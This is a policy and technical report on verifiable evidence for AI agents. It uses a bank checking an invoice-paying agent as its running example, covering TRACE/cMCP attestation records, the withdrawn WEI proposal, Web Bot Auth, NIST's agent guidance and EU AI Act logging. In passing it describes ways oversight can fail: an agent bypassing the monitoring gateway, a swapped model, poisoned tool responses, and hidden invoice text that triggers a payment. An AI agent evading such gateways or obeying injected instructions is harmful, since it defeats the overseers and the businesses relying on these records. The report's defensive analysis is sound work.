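cMCP's command for checking a record reflects this. Its only compulsory input is the record, but it has options for the approved policy's hash, the hash of the list of approved tools, a maximum age, trusted keys and the tool log. If the bank left out all the options, it would mostly be checking the record against itself.

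For example, the name of the sample's *rim_uri* field suggests a link to a manifest of reference values, but the address in it belongs to AMD's service for chip certificates. AMD can vouch for its chip, but it doesn't know what measurement the furniture maker's machine image should produce.

The bank can save most of these items for later use, but it can't save proof that the machine is sound now. The sample contains no nonce, and by default cMCP treats a hardware attestation as fresh for 24 hours. A machine could therefore keep producing acceptable records for up to a day after an attacker took it over. An encrypted connection to the gateway wouldn't solve this by itself. IETF's *REIM* (2026), an Internet-Draft, distinguishes the nonces that show evidence is fresh from the random values used to set up a connection. To learn the machine's present state, the bank has to call back to the machine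 that issued the record, send it a nonce and wait for signed evidence in return.

The claim is therefore roughly right for an old payment, provided somebody kept the supporting material. It is wrong for a payment the bank is about to release, unless the bank accepts evidence that may be a day old.

### Three bad payments with good records

Every check in the previous list can succeed while the furniture maker's money goes to a fraudster.

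The agent may use a model hosted by another company, outside the TEE. The host could replace it with a cheaper model that overlooks a changed account number. The record would still contain the original model's name, because the gateway attests its own software and takes no part in the exchange with the model. Fixing this would require running the model in the measured environment or getting a separate attested record from the host. Large models need GPUs. TRACE 0.1 lists NVIDIA's H100 as a supported platform, but AgenTrust still described GPU support in cMCP as planned.

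Alternatively, the right model may receive false data from a tool. The agent asks the supplier database for the timber yard's account and receives the fraudster's. The record correctly shows that the gateway allowed the lookup and then the payment. Siddique says that the evidence currently stops at the gateway, and that the project plans to extend it to the tool server's response. The bank could then confirm that the response came from genuine database software, but it still couldn't tell whether somebody had typed the wrong account number into the database.

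The policy itself may also be bad. If the furniture maker's approved rules permit any payment below €5,000 with a valid order number, the gateway allows the fraudulent payment, and the record contains the approved hash and the mode "enforce". Even a policy that permitted everything would have a valid hash. Siddique acknowledges that attestation "does not prove that the policy is the right policy".

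The bank could ask to read the rules, but the furniture maker might not want to reveal its payment limits. An auditor could instead read the rules in confidence and sign a statement giving their hash and an opinion of them. The bank could then use TRACE to confirm that the gateway had loaded the same rules the auditor read.

### Limits that the project acknowledges

Mboizi (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that the project acknowledges TRACE's limits in its documentation. TRACE doesn't protect a TEE against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use, and it doesn't record a model's internal reasoning. The project advises companies to use TRACE as one layer of a larger security system. Mboizi adds that the evidence doesn't prove that a model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful.

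Siddique excludes attackers who have physical possession of the machine. He cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracted signing keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems. The attack used a device that sits between the processor and its memory and costs less than $1,000.

cMCP has further gaps of its own. AgenTrust lists the risk that performance-monitoring tools will copy the contents of tool calls, that somebody will inject a different configuration while the gateway is running, or that a developer will install a malicious package with a nearly identical name. An agent can also try to reach a tool without going through the gateway, which would leave the record incomplete, and the sandbox meant to prevent this is experimental.

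The project has also toned down a privacy claim. In June, *Hardware-attested MCP runtime* described the signed record as the only thing to leave the TEE. That can't be literally true, because the gateway has to pass each permitted call to a tool. According to the October documentation, the tool server is outside the TEE, and what the host can read depends partly on the rules for outgoing connections.

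Another limit comes from a change to MCP, which has had no sessions since its version of 28 July 2026. Any server copy can now handle any request, so no single component necessarily sees the whole interaction. Siddique considers this a good reason to attach evidence to each call. By default, however, cMCP produces one record per session, and in AgenTrust's example the caller supplies the session's name. If a furniture maker's agent used two session names in one afternoon, the bank might receive a record of the first session and never learn of the second. cMCP can produce a record for every call, but the operator has to turn that on.

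TII contributed protection against future quantum computers. It isn't visible in the sample, whose key uses the P-256 curve, or in cMCP's records, which use Ed25519. A sufficiently large quantum computer could forge both of these common types of signature. This hardly matters for a payment dispute next year, but it could matter for records that a company must keep for decades.

### From OPAQUE to the Linux Foundation

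In June the project planned to submit TRACE to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation. On 25 August the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that OPAQUE had contributed TRACE directly to it and promised vendor-neutral governance. The announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, as host of the technical work.

Infosecurity Magazine had repeated the claim about CoSAI, then learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of CoSAI from their statements. The magazine gave no reason for the removal. The removal left open who would decide what goes into the next version of TRACE, which vendor-neutral governance is supposed to settle. The Linux Foundation can own a project's name and set rules for its meetings while one company's engineers write nearly all the text.

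Development has continued under AgenTrust. Version 0.2 has a new profile name, which still contains an AgenTrust web domain but a slightly different one from version 0.1. A strict verifier written for the old name would reject records with the new one until somebody updated it. The gateway, cMCP, has also changed quickly. A trial configuration of cMCP 0.3.0 let anyone who could reach the machine over the network access the gateway without a password, and version 0.4.0 will not start that way.

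Accounts of Microsoft's role in creating TRACE differ slightly. The Linux Foundation counts Microsoft among the five developers, while Arabian Reseller's *TII Joins TRACE Initiative to Build Open Standard for Verifiable AI* says the other four developed it "with support from Microsoft". *AGT Conformance*, part of the documentation for Microsoft's agent governance toolkit, adds TRACE to the toolkit's highest level for customers who need hardware evidence that an outsider can check offline.

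TRACE does well on the first test of openness because anyone can read the specification. The right to implement it is less certain. The specification's Creative Commons licence permits copying and adaptation but excludes patents, and cMCP's MIT licence doesn't mention them. A patent promise from the five backers would settle whether others have that right.

OPAQUE's interests are most likely to conflict with the bank's over the choice of verifier. cMCP includes a free verifier that works offline, but Siddique proposes a model in which producing evidence is open and "being the authority that vouches for it at scale is commercial". He compares this to website certificates, where the format is open and companies compete to issue them. He concedes that a commercial authority would bring back some of the concentration that an open format is meant to avoid, and that a format tends to drift towards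 the needs of its largest implementer. At present the largest implementer appears to be OPAQUE's own circle. The model would be acceptable if the bank could change authorities without asking its customers to change their software, but a neutral standard would have to guarantee that.

### What 135,000 downloads count

The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE from PyPI in about ten weeks, or about 1,930 a day. This is a weak measure of use because downloads can be automated. Software companies run tests that install packages from scratch, often many times a day, and other services copy everything on PyPI. Twenty developers who each triggered ten test runs a day, with ten fresh installations per run, would produce 2,000 downloads a day.

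The figure could also undercount use, since a company can download the package once and distribute it internally. But even a real user may only be reading the format or trying the gateway on a laptop, where its records are not backed by hardware. The number of organisations that produce hardware-backed records would be a better measure. The number of banks, auditors or customers that refuse to act without such a record would be better still. Siddique writes that an open evidence format becomes a standard only "when more than one party relies on it".

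### The Evidence Envelope and the problem of translation

One of TRACE's competitors is VERIDIC's *Evidence Envelope Specification* (2026), published in April, which defines a signed record of an agent's interactions and a separate record of their outcome. It would give the bank rather different evidence than TRACE about the same payment.

| | TRACE 0.1 | Evidence Envelope 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | A workload running under a policy on measured hardware | An agent's interaction and its outcome |
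| Authority to act | The policy's hash | The authorisation and the chain of delegation |
| Main checks | Signature, hardware, policy and tool log | Two hashes, a signature and a check for gaps in the sequence |
| What the checker needs | The outside material listed earlier | The record, the previous record's hash and the issuer's public key |

The Evidence Envelope is much easier to verify because its four checks involve no hardware. For the same reason, they can't detect whether somebody tampered with the software before it signed the record. But unlike TRACE's sample, the envelope has a field for the chain of delegation, which the bank needs to show that the payment agent had authority to spend €4,200.

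The *Evidence Envelope Specification* doesn't cover custody (storage, access control and key management). Any company that follows the specification may provide custody. VERIDIC can therefore publish the format while its record-keeping service stays proprietary, much as OPAQUE hopes to sell trust in an open format. A furniture maker that chooses such a service should make sure it can export the whole sequence of records, because checking each record requires the hash of the previous one.

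Converting a record from one format to another is easy for fields that mean the same thing in both, such as a time or a tool's name, but harder for the others. Converting a TRACE record to an Evidence Envelope would mean putting the hardware measurement in an extra field that other verifiers might ignore. In the opposite direction, TRACE would have no field for the chain of delegation.

A field's meaning can also change during conversion. Suppose cMCP runs in advisory mode and its rules forbid a payment. The log entry contains "deny", but the payment goes through anyway. If a converter copied the decision but not the mode, the new record would make the payment look blocked. Microsoft's toolkit can send a decision to a person for approval, whereas cMCP has three outcomes: allow, deny and redact. Recording a payment sent for approval as "allow" would omit that a person had to approve it. "Confidential"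 may also be the highest data class at one company and the second lowest at another.

The original signature isn't valid for the converted record, because it covers the original bytes. The converter can sign the new version, but the bank then has to trust the converter as well as the furniture maker. Attaching the original record to the translation is safer, because anyone who doubts the translation can check it against the original. But this makes the file larger and requires the bank to keep a verifier for the old format, which removes much of the convenience of converting.

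Fully translating between formats is therefore probably the wrong goal. TRACE, Birkholz and colleagues' conversation records, and the Evidence Envelope could remain separate if they shared an identifier for each action and a small set of terms with fixed meanings. For example, "denied" would have to mean that the gateway stopped the call. The bank could then match a TRACE record of the machine with an Evidence Envelope containing the delegation, and check each signature in its original form.

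## Web Environment Integrity, a withdrawn attestation proposal

Shared terms would help the bank read records in several formats, but they wouldn't stop a few companies from deciding whose records are accepted. In April 2023, four Google engineers published a design for Web Environment Integrity (WEI), which would have let websites check their visitors' devices. The design was public, and any browser maker could have implemented it. Google dropped it about six months later, after critics argued that websites would use it to turn away people using a browser or operating system that a handful of companies hadn't approved.

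### How a website would have checked its visitors

Bots click on advertisements, open fake accounts and guess passwords. To spot them, many websites use *fingerprinting*: collecting enough details about a device, such as its fonts and screen size, to tell it apart from nearly all others. Fingerprinting also lets companies track people from site to site. *Web Environment Integrity Explainer* (Wiser, Benko and colleagues, 2023) proposed replacing fingerprinting with a signed token that revealed much less.

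1. The web page asks an "attester" for a token and supplies a hash of the request it is about to make.
2. The attester judges the device and signs a token containing its verdict and the hash. The hash prevents a thief from using the token for a different request.
3. The page passes the token to the website's server.
4. The server checks the signature and the hash, then decides whether it trusts this attester and whether to serve the visitor.

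Google's "attester" had roughly the job that RFC 9334 gives to a verifier. The token would have contained the attester's name ("Google Play", for example) and its verdict on whether the device was trustworthy. Wiser and colleagues ruled out including a unique device number but hadn't decided whether to name the browser.

WEI had a published format and let each website choose which attesters to trust, so it seemed to offer free choice of verifier, one of the four parts of openness. Visitors had much less choice. Wiser and colleagues expected most attesters to come from the makers of operating systems, so a website that didn't trust Google Play would have had few other ways to check an Android phone.

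### Withholding tokens from some visitors

Wiser and colleagues recognised that websites might exclude some browsers or operating systems. They wanted to require attesters to serve every browser that met baseline requirements on the same terms. Their main safeguard was a *holdback*, in which a device that could supply a token would sometimes act as if it couldn't. In a reply on GitHub, reposted as *Google employee responds to all the negative feedback WEI*, Wiser suggested withholding tokens 5% or 10% of the time.

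Suppose a website has 100,000 human visitors a day, of whom 98,000 have devices that support WEI, plus 1,000 bots that send no tokens. If the site refuses everyone without a token, it loses 2,000 human visitors. A 5% holdback withholds tokens from another 4,900, raising the loss to 6,900, which the site might not accept. But the holdback also makes a missing token less informative, because the share of bots among visitors without tokens falls from a third to about one in eight.

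Anti-fraud companies had already told Google that a holdback would make tokens less useful, Wiser (2023) wrote in *Intent to Prototype*, a discussion on the mailing list for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Rick Byers, who helps approve new Chromium features, pointed out there that the same complaint applied to anyone using an old or brand-new browser. Websites that couldn't tolerate missing tokens from the holdback wouldn't tolerate them from a new competing browser either.

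The digital-rights group EFF doubted that the holdback would protect anyone. EFF predicted in *WEI?* that many websites would accept the loss, or tell visitors to reset their browser data until they got a token. EFF also saw a conflict of interest for Google, because a small holdback would help its advertising business authenticate more clicks, while a large one would mainly help rival browsers. At a September 2023 meeting of the web standards body W3C, Google's presenter conceded part of this criticism, saying that neither browsers nor users had a reason to maintain the holdback and that users could override it (minutes published as *Fighting Fraud without Fingerprinting*).

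### The objections and Google's replies

Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) argues that Web Environment Integrity would have taken control from users by letting attesters decide which devices and operating systems were acceptable and letting websites decide which software to admit. If websites had kept lists of approved browsers, building a new browser would have become almost impossible.

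The browser maker Vivaldi's *What’s happening with Google’s new “dangerous” Web-Environment-Integrity specification* expected Google, Microsoft and Apple to judge browsers on their own systems and asked who would do so on Linux. Refusing to implement WEI would not have helped a small browser much, since websites could have turned its users away. Google could also have required tokens on its own sites or on sites that carry its advertisements. Brave's chief executive, Brendan Eich, still announced that his browser would not include WEI, as gHacks' *Brave Browser won't support Google's Web Environment Integrity API* (2023) reported.

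Other critics doubted that WEI would stop fraud. Byers observed that a bot could operate a fully attested device through its screen, keyboard and mouse. Chris Palmer, a former Chrome engineer, noted that fraudsters could also hire people cheaply. Attesting the device does not reveal whether its user is being paid to click on advertisements.

Google replied that WEI wouldn't restrict extensions or modified browsers. Vivaldi answered that extensions can automate a website, so either bots would get through or Google would have to restrict extensions later. Wiser, also replying for Google, warned that without a replacement for fingerprinting, websites would add more login screens and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from bots. That warning has held up better, since Mozilla now reports that people who use private windows or VPNs meet registration walls, block pages and endless CAPTCHAs.

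EFF didn't want to ban remote attestation, and gave the example of a manufacturer checking its voting machines in the field, where the party responsible for the machine wants the check. The furniture maker might likewise agree to let its bank check the invoice agent's cloud machine. But if every bank demanded evidence from the same two cloud companies, the furniture maker would have little more choice than a visitor to a website that required WEI.

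### Withdrawal and a narrower Android version

Google said at the September meeting that it was no longer exploring WEI for the web. On 2 November 2023 it formally withdrew the proposal and promised to remove the code from Chromium. Chromium's review process had given critics some leverage, because even a limited trial in Chrome needed approval from people such as Byers, who had written in July that he would not approve the proposal as it stood.

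In its place, Google (2023) announced an experimental tool called the Android WebView Media Integrity API. A WebView is the component that displays web pages inside an app. Companies whose video or audio plays in a WebView could use the tool to learn whether the device and the app pass Google's checks. Google promised to leave out user and device identifiers and to let apps withhold their names. It said it had no plans to extend the tool to browsers or beyond embedded media.

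Wiser and colleagues had argued that lock-in matters less in WebViews because apps can already use attestation. That is a reasonable argument for limiting the tool to apps. But the tool works only on devices with Google Mobile Services, so someone whose phone lacks them might still be unable to play the video.

Apple had already deployed a similar system, Private Access Tokens, in 2022. It uses Privacy Pass, an IETF standard that lets a website check a token without linking it to the person who received it. Mozilla praises the system's privacy and its limit on tokens per person. But a separate company issues the tokens, and a device can get them only if Apple vouches for it. Mozilla says that opening the system to other ways of vouching for people would weaken its privacy. In the Chromium discussion, Lauren Liberda explained why Apple's tokens had done less harm than WEI might. Few websites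 would turn away everybody without an Apple device, but many might rely on a feature that Chrome also had. On this view, market share matters much more than whether the format is published.

### Web Bot Auth and signed agents

The argument returned in 2025, over AI agents. In May, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, proposed a protocol called Web Bot Auth, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*. Unlike WEI, the protocol doesn't assess the visitor's hardware or software. Vercel, Shopify and Visa have implemented it.

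Suppose the invoice agent collects invoices from the timber yard's website.

1. The furniture maker publishes the agent's public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and indicates where to find the public one.
3. The website, or Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the key and checks the signature.
4. The website decides whether to let the agent in.

The signature gives the timber yard a stable way to recognise the agent. TinyFish's *Web Bot Auth signs the sender* cautions that the signature doesn't establish the agent's purpose or what it is authorised to do. A missing signature isn't evidence of malice.

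The IETF approved a working group for the protocol in October 2025. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, the group planned to submit the authentication method for approval by April 2026 and operating advice by August. An earlier request to form the group, also titled *Web Bot Auth*, had excluded most "agentic" uses because they were more uncertain and complex. Companies have therefore been using the protocol for agents while standardisation has focused on simpler bots.

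Anyone can create a key, so whoever keeps the list of accepted keys has the power to exclude agents. Cloudflare has a category for "signed agents", which act for a company's customers and not necessarily for the company itself. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* names the first four partners as ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. Cloudflare also put its own remote browser service in the category, so it classifies products that compete with its own.

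In October 2025, Cloudflare proposed a registry format that would let anyone publish a list of addresses where agents' keys can be found. Websites could then choose whose lists to trust. An accompanying Internet-Draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), defines a card on which an agent's operator can state its identity, purpose and expected request rate. The operator writes the card, so a fraudster could claim a harmless purpose.

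*Web Bot Auth, not for agents* (Nemethi, 2025) accepts signed requests as the right foundation but objects to Cloudflare being both arbiter and point of entry. *Cloudflare's Signed Agents System Criticized as Internet Gatekeeping* (positiveblue) calls the scheme a vendor's list of approved agents, not a real internet protocol. *Cloudflare's troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper* (Tech Policy Press) had already criticised a related list of AI bots to block, which Cloudflare can change on its own, and asked whether a new crawler competing with one of Cloudflare's partners might be added to it.

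Cloudflare answers that anyone can implement the standards it uses and that website owners choose their own identity providers. Its *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes the company as "one option, not the whole stack". That is a fair defence of the protocol, because the timber yard could check signatures without Cloudflare. It is a less convincing defence of the lists, because a small business that pays Cloudflare to filter its traffic will probably keep the default settings, and the furniture maker can't change them. If Cloudflare classified the invoice agent as unwanted, the agent might not get through even with a valid signature.

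### What would limit a gatekeeper's power

Having several accepted verifiers would help most, because an agent refused by one could go to another. Mozilla sketched such a system, *Private Access Control Tokens* (PACT), after a workshop with Cloudflare, Chrome and others in May 2026. It is based on the idea that websites mainly need to limit how much each visitor does, and don't need to approve the visitor's software. Any organisation that can vouch for something scarce, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number, could act as an *Anchor* and issue endorsements. A *Moderator*, usually the website itself, would choose which Anchors to accept and issue a credential in exchange for an endorsement. It could then raise or lower the visitor's allowance based on their behaviour. An agent could carry its user's credential, or its operator could become an Anchor and vouch for it.

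To protect privacy, PACT would hide which accepted Anchor had vouched for a visitor. The website would therefore have to give all newcomers the same initial allowance, in practice the one suited to its weakest Anchor. A careless Anchor would also be hard to identify. Mozilla proposes combining encrypted reports to score each Anchor without exposing individual visitors, but PACT had no draft specification in June 2026. Mozilla acknowledges that large Moderators could concentrate power much as today's anti-abuse companies do.

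Published acceptance rules would show a refused developer what to fix, but attackers could read them too. Wiser and colleagues considered having attesters recommend browsers under clear criteria, so that a new browser would have to convince a few attesters instead of every website. At the W3C meeting, a member of Google's advertising-fraud team said that attackers struggle to imitate ordinary visitors partly because they can't work out what normal traffic looks like. Cloudflare could publish its rules for listing an agent and keep its methods for detecting abuse secret, but it would then need to tell a delisted developer enough to answer the accusation.

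Someone other than the company that made the list should decide appeals, by a set deadline. Keeping the agent out until then could ruin a small developer whose appeal is justified, while letting it in gives a real fraudster more time. A reduced allowance during the appeal would limit both kinds of damage. Appeals also need records of what went wrong, which can conflict with privacy. Wiser and colleagues gave this as a reason for not using Privacy Pass, whose tokens reveal so little that websites can't tell the attester which of its verdicts were mistaken.

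Small developers need an inexpensive way to get an identity, but if new identities are free, an attacker can create thousands. One solution is a low starting allowance that grows with good behaviour, although it would slow down honest newcomers. Open-source agents that run on people's own computers pose another problem. If every copy of Goose contained the same private key, anybody could extract it and impersonate Goose. Separate keys would prevent this, but websites could then recognise the same user on every visit. PACT's credentials are meant to prevent such tracking. A newcomer without an endorsement could still get a credential by creating an account or solving a CAPTCHA, but Mozilla itself says that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do.

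## Public standards and law in the United States and the European Union

Companies such as Cloudflare have so far written their own rules for accepting agents. By December 2026, the US government had published voluntary guidance on agents, and the EU had passed binding rules on record-keeping and then postponed them. Neither gave the furniture maker's bank a right to evidence it could check for itself.

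### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that publishes technical guidance and helps industry write standards. It launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative has three pillars:

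- helping industry develop agent standards, and promoting US leadership in international standards bodies
- encouraging open-source protocols for agents
- research into agent security and identity.

Under the first pillar, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines, according to its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The research is meant to cover how agents prove their identity and to produce security evaluations that consumers can use to compare products.

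A voluntary guideline can become compulsory if somebody writes it into a contract. The US defence department did this with CMMC Level 2, whose requirements come from a NIST publication. The bank could also require its customers' agents to follow a NIST guideline, but the guideline would need to be specific enough for the bank to check whether an agent complies.

NIST has not yet published a standard for verifying agents. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised useful but narrower guidelines on preventing misuse of tokens, the strings of data that programs present to gain access. Better protection might have hindered the agents that entered Hugging Face with exposed tokens, but it wouldn't have shown whose agents they were.

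In October, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act without instructions. It calls AI "super intelligence" because a recent executive order told federal agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It advises them to send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, work with independent auditors, protect their monitoring tools, and collect and keep evidence.

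The practices also call for tamper-resistant logs, trusted timestamps and records of actions that the system refused, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an article sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust. The developer would still hold these logs. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims exposed.

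Under the practices, an unauthorised payment counts as a "control incident" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to make it. If hidden text in an invoice caused the payment, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the agent's action as instructed. Investigators may struggle to classify a payment because they must first find out why the agent made it, which is often the hardest thing to establish.

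### About 650 replies on agent identity

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds working examples with commercial products, published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* in February 2026 and requested comments by 2 April. NCCoE asked how to identify agents, limit their permissions, audit them and achieve *non-repudiation*, meaning that nobody can credibly deny an action later.

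The NCCoE received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, told a conference that respondents disagreed about whether agent standards should be "evolutionary" or "revolutionary", and that more of them favoured evolutionary standards. Respondents suggested existing tools, including SPIFFE and WIMSE for workload identity. NIST decided to cover consumers' agents as well as companies', and to start with baseline requirements for telling agents from people and showing who delegated a task.

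The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments on an online resource hub. It now accepts feedback continuously instead of setting deadlines, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

On 27 October, NIST published ten design tenets shaped by the responses. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that, under the tenets, each agent is accountable in its own right and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a tamper-evident trail that it can't alter.

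The last tenet comes closest to what the bank needs, but it protects the trail only from the agent. The furniture maker's administrators might still be able to alter the trail undetected unless an outsider held a recent hash of it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet every tenet. The project is due to end with a practice guide that includes example systems and build instructions.

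### Extending old standards or building new ones

The argument for extending existing standards is that most of the failures are old. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August blog post, lists people sharing their passwords with agents, keys that stay valid for too long, permissions that are too broad, and users who click "allow" without reading. If a furniture maker gives its agent the finance director's bank password, the bank can't tell who made a payment. The same problem arises when the finance director shares the password with a colleague.

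NIST also points to existing technology that could replace the shared password:

1. OAuth gives the agent its own token.
2. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the token specify what it allows, such as one payment of €4,200 to a particular account.
3. Another extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties the token to a private key, so a thief needs the key as well.
4. Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, would carry the limits along when one agent hands the task to another.

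Banks already use some of the older parts of this system, and engineers have spent years finding faults in those parts, which is a big advantage over a new protocol with unknown faults. Replies to a separate NIST request on agent security showed similar support. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) found a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, were the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

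Supporters of new standards argue that the old ones assume a different kind of user. Aegis Labs (2026) told the NCCoE that identity systems designed for people and ordinary software don't extend cleanly to agents, which need their own category and their own way of granting permission. Commenters on NIST's blog post raised two problems. First, an agent may receive permission at the start of a task and then change tools, delegate work or find another route to its goal. Each step may be valid even if together they depart from what the user wanted. Second, permissions limit what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

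A commenter from Hushmesh, a cryptographic identity company, made the best argument for a new architecture. When the bank accepts the furniture maker's agent, it also relies on the furniture maker's administrators, cloud company and key storage. If that agent calls an accounting firm's agent, the bank also relies on those of the accounting firm. An OAuth token doesn't show these dependencies, so Hushmesh wants new identifiers that would make each one verifiable.

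Aegis Labs and Hushmesh have a commercial interest in promoting their own designs, and sellers of existing identity products have one in extending the standards those products use. For the invoice payment, extending the existing standards seems better because it could remove shared passwords and overly broad permissions now. Hushmesh's criticism applies mainly to chains of agents in different organisations. Remote attestation already addresses part of it, so the new work may be more about connecting attestation to delegation than replacing OAuth. Neither approach would stop an agent from using a valid permission to pay a fraudulent invoice.

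More identification can also harm the agent's user. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and lets them attend a job interview without their employer knowing. If several services could link that agent's activities, they could learn much more about the user than they could from ordinary web browsing. Flanagan observes that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. The bank needs to know which customer's account to debit, but the timber yard may only need to know that somebody has allowed the agent to collect invoices.

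### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires *high-risk* AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and those that perform safety functions in certain regulated products. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed, and the *deployer*, which uses it, to keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

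Paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties probably wouldn't cover the invoice agent. They would cover an agent that ranked job applicants for the furniture maker. If that agent rejected an applicant in March 2028, the furniture maker might be free to delete the log in September. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping their conversation records for at least 12 months.

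The Act gives authorities access to logs when they make a reasoned request. A rejected applicant may have a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but that right doesn't cover the log. Article 12 doesn't require anyone to sign the log, chain its hashes or deposit a copy elsewhere. The furniture maker could get into legal trouble for giving an authority an altered log, but the authority might not be able to detect the alteration from the log itself. Providers of hiring systems assess their own compliance, so no outside examiner has to inspect the logging before they sell a system.

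These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including logging, by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. Companies may comply in another way, but they then have to show that they meet the requirements.

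The most relevant international text is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging. In 2025 it became a Draft International Standard, a stage at which national standards bodies vote on the text and can still ask for changes. The draft covers common logging capabilities, requirements and a model for organising the information. CEN and CENELEC included it in their European work, along with prEN 18229-1, a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight.

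A common logging format would help an investigator read records from several suppliers, but the records would not be independently verifiable unless the standards also required signatures and a way to detect deletions. The standards are meant to fill in the Act's requirements, so there is little reason for them to require evidence for outsiders that the Act doesn't mention.

### Outside audits

Auditors could also create demand for verifiable records. Illinois's SB 315 concerns outside audits of AI developers, and California's approach includes a registry of auditors. A registry can help customers find auditors, but it doesn't by itself establish which records an auditor must examine or what counts as adequate evidence.

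In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six technology companies voluntarily committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The bank isn't a party to the accord and can't use it to demand an auditor's findings.

The details of an audit matter more than the requirement to have one. An audit could involve reading a company's policies and interviewing its staff, or selecting payments at random and checking their signatures, receipts and hardware evidence. In the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI chose the period under review and excluded its own safeguards from the scope. An audit law that left those decisions to the company could produce many reports with the same gaps.

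### From an Internet-Draft to a standard

Many proposals for agent records and identity start as Internet-Drafts, and their official format can make them look more authoritative than they are. The usual path to a standard is as follows.

1. Somebody submits a draft to the IETF. It expires after six months unless someone updates it.
2. If there is enough interest in a new problem, supporters may hold a session to discuss whether the IETF should form a working group. At the IETF's San Francisco meeting, such a session considered Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, or AUDIT, according to Flanagan.
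3. A working group may adopt the draft. The group then decides on changes, even if the original author remains the editor.
4. When the group reaches rough consensus, the rest of the IETF can comment, and a steering group reviews the text.
5. If the steering group approves it, the draft becomes an RFC, a permanent numbered document. Only some RFCs are standards.

| Standing | Example | What it means |
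|---|---|---|
| Individual draft | The conversation records draft | Its authors have submitted it |
| Working-group draft | EAT Attestation Results | A group has agreed to work on it |
| Informational RFC | RFC 9334, on attestation architecture | The IETF has published it, but not as a standard |
| Proposed Standard | RFC 9711, on the Entity Attestation Token | The IETF has approved it as a standard |
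| Internet Standard | CBOR, a data format that EAT can use | Independent implementations work together and are in wide use |

*AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026), a draft written at a company called Certisyn, can be mistaken for an IETF standard. Hillier calls it a "standard" throughout and uses the IETF's formal terms for requirements. The draft also names the "Network Working Group", but this is a traditional label on drafts and isn't evidence that a group has adopted them. Its intended status is informational, so even publication as an RFC wouldn't make it an IETF standard. According to its own notice, readers should cite it only as work in progress.

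A draft can be good without formal standing. Engineers can build and test it, and they often find faults faster that way than by reading it. But if the bank wrote an individual draft into its contracts, the author could change the draft next month or let it expire. The bank should at least name the exact version and keep a copy.

### Conformance tests and patents

Two companies can read a formally approved standard differently. A *conformance test* helps to find such differences. A test for attestation evidence could run each verifier on the same 100 files, each with an expected verdict. Some files would be sound, and others would contain an old nonce, a missing GPU report or a signature from the wrong key. If one verifier accepted a file that another rejected, their developers would have a specific disagreement to resolve.

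The Hillier draft requires that the same claims and evidence always produce the same result, and it doesn't allow partial conformance. But it leaves the scoring method out of scope, so a second company couldn't build a scoring program from the text and expect it to agree with Certisyn's. The protocol's operator also chooses which organisations can jointly issue results. A public test with expected answers would quickly expose the missing rules.

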